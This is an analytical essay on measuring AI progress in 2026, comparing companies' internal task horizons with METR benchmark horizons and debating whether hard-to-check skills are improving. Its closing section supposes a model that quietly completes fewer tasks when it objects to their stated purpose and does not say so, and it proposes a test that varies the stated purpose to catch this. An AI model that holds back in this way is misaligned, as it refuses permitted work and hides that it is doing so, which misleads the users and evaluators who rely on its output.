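The kinds of task also changed between March and October, so better models may not account for the whole improvement. If agents succeeded at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, raising the share of routine tasks from 26% to 72% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any change in the models. OpenAI's models did improve over those months, but the success rates can't show how much of the rise came from people learning what to delegate.

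The rates can be turned into rough time horizons. If the middle of each range stands for the whole range, and a logistic curve like METR's runs through the two points, the results are:

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The gap between them widened because agents' log-odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. Agents became much more useful for work that someone will check, but not much more dependable on short tasks.

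The 80% figures are uncertain because they describe tasks much shorter than any in the data. If agents had finished 32% rather than 35% of the longest tasks in October, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam converted models' benchmark scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into predicted METR horizons and compared these with the horizons inside the companies. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Google had published its data in the model card, or technical description, for Gemini 4 Argon.

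Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September had a predicted horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies that he used internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. His figure for OpenAI is reasonable, since the rough calculation above gave 16 minutes from OpenAI's success rates. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer than 133 and 177 because they compare each company's horizon with a prediction for matching models.

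The gap is therefore large, but the two kinds of task differ in several ways that affect its size.

The two 80% horizons may not measure the same thing. Moss argued that METR's figure applies to a task of average difficulty for its length, and that a horizon for randomly chosen tasks would be about ten times shorter. OpenAI's success rates cover whatever tasks its researchers delegated. Dividing Naam's ratios by ten would leave a gap of only three or four times. However, Moss's point can't explain the gap at 50% success, where the two definitions agree. At that level, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours on METR's tasks, 18 times the 2.2 hours inside OpenAI.

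The two measures also use different people's time. METR counts the hours a capable newcomer would need, while OpenAI's tasks come from researchers who know the project. METR's engineers did some tasks from their own code about ten times as fast as contractors. If OpenAI's two-hour tasks would take a newcomer 20 hours, most of the gap at 50% disappears.

Some real tasks are also impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a fault that isn't there, or to pursue an idea that can't work. METR bases task lengths on the times of people who succeeded, so its tasks are mostly possible. Suppose 15% of the tasks in a company are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. For a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and the slope used earlier to illustrate METR's curve, raising the required success rate from 80% to 94% shortens the horizon from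 2 hours to 24 minutes.

The remaining difference, which Naam emphasises, is that benchmarks favour clear tasks that a program can score, while real work is messier. His figures are good evidence that a METR horizon is not the length of job that an employee can safely hand over, but they are weaker evidence about growth. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, and the rough calculation supports this at 80% success. At 50% success, however, the internal horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months that METR found on its own tasks.

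### METR's tests of judgement

METR's report of November 2026 included tasks that no program could score. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who then rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models scored the arguments worse than people did.

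METR itself used milder wording, rating the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two descriptions are somewhat at odds, though a design might meet a minimum standard and still be of no use to researchers who already have better ideas.

These ratings rank the models but don't measure how far apart they are. They show that models improved at designing tests during the year, but not whether they improved faster or slower than in the year before. METR's researchers may also raise their standards if they see better designs every year, and then give the same design a lower rating.

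Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming UC Berkeley professor, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests. He wasn't surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks, and said much more work was needed to understand this fully. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's report, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR had seen a similar weakness in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, according to METR (2026), it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Such mistakes can make good technical work useless, as when an agent speeds up a program by 30% but the program's speed didn't matter.

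In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers also criticised agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

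### Whether only checkable skills are growing fast

Many people accept that AI is improving quickly at mathematics and programming but doubt that this extends to other work. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. If training works only where checking is quick, models could become far better than people at some tasks and stay mediocre at the rest.

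This view is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that its evidence of faster progress might not extend to tasks that are harder to check. It is also consistent with METR's results on judgement tasks and with the gap Naam found.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that this argument confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks that models are only a couple of years behind on skills that are hard to check, and that they are improving quickly at those too. His main evidence, with the chief doubt about each item, is:

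| Kind of work | Todd's evidence | Chief doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Judging conceptual arguments | Steady improvement over three years, on course to match experts in the first half of 2028 | The test rewards agreement with experts |
| Designing AI experiments | Progress sped up around the start of 2026 | A computer can measure the result |
| Legal tasks | GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 about 16% in November | Growth from near zero is hard to interpret |
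| Creative writing | The best models' ratings from users have risen steadily | Users may be voting for style |
| Books | About 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-written, and these earn about 10% of revenue | Sales show demand and low cost as well as quality |

The first two are the most relevant to research. For the test of conceptual arguments, Redwood Research collected over a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and the researchers compare the scores. This is good evidence that models are getting better at a kind of thinking with no simple answer key. But the test would stop working once models reached about the level of the experts. A model that noticed a flaw the experts had missed would lose points for disagreeing with them, so its score would level off even if its judgement kept improving.

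The experiment-design test is meant to measure research taste, the ability to choose good questions and good ways to answer them. A model plans experiments on, for example, how best to adapt another model to a task. Reaching the same result with less computation counts as better taste. Because that can be checked, the test is weak evidence about research taste in work whose outcome nobody can score for years.

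This problem affects the whole dispute, because researchers need a reliable way to score work before they can draw a trend, and developers can use the same scores for training. The skills that are hardest to check therefore have the least data, and Todd's examples can't show how quickly those skills are improving.

Todd thinks the difference between checkable and uncheckable work is only a matter of degree. He argues that the usual training methods still work when checking is slow, but take longer. He also expects skills to carry over from tasks that are easy to check to tasks that are not, though Forethought found that this had happened only weakly so far. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

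The two sides agree on most of the facts about today's models. They disagree about whether the gap will close, and the gap's present size doesn't show which side is right. Suppose models are now two years behind on judgement. The gap will still be two years in 2030 if judgement improves as fast as programming, but it will have grown to four years if judgement improves half as fast. Judgement would improve in either case, which is why Todd expects four more years of existing trends to take AI past people at many of these tasks.

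The evidence shows that AI is improving at more than mathematics and programming, but not that it is improving at everything at the same rate. Todd himself makes a concession about the skills that would matter most if AI took over research.

### Low scores from unwillingness

A model can also do badly on a task it is able to do because it is unwilling to do it. Suppose an older model completes 20% of a set of coding tasks, whatever their purpose. A newer model completes 30%, but only 20% when the instructions give a purpose it objects to, and it doesn't mention that it is holding back.

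Someone testing both models only with that purpose would see no improvement, even though the newer model is more capable. Testers could check for this behaviour by giving a model the same work with different stated purposes.
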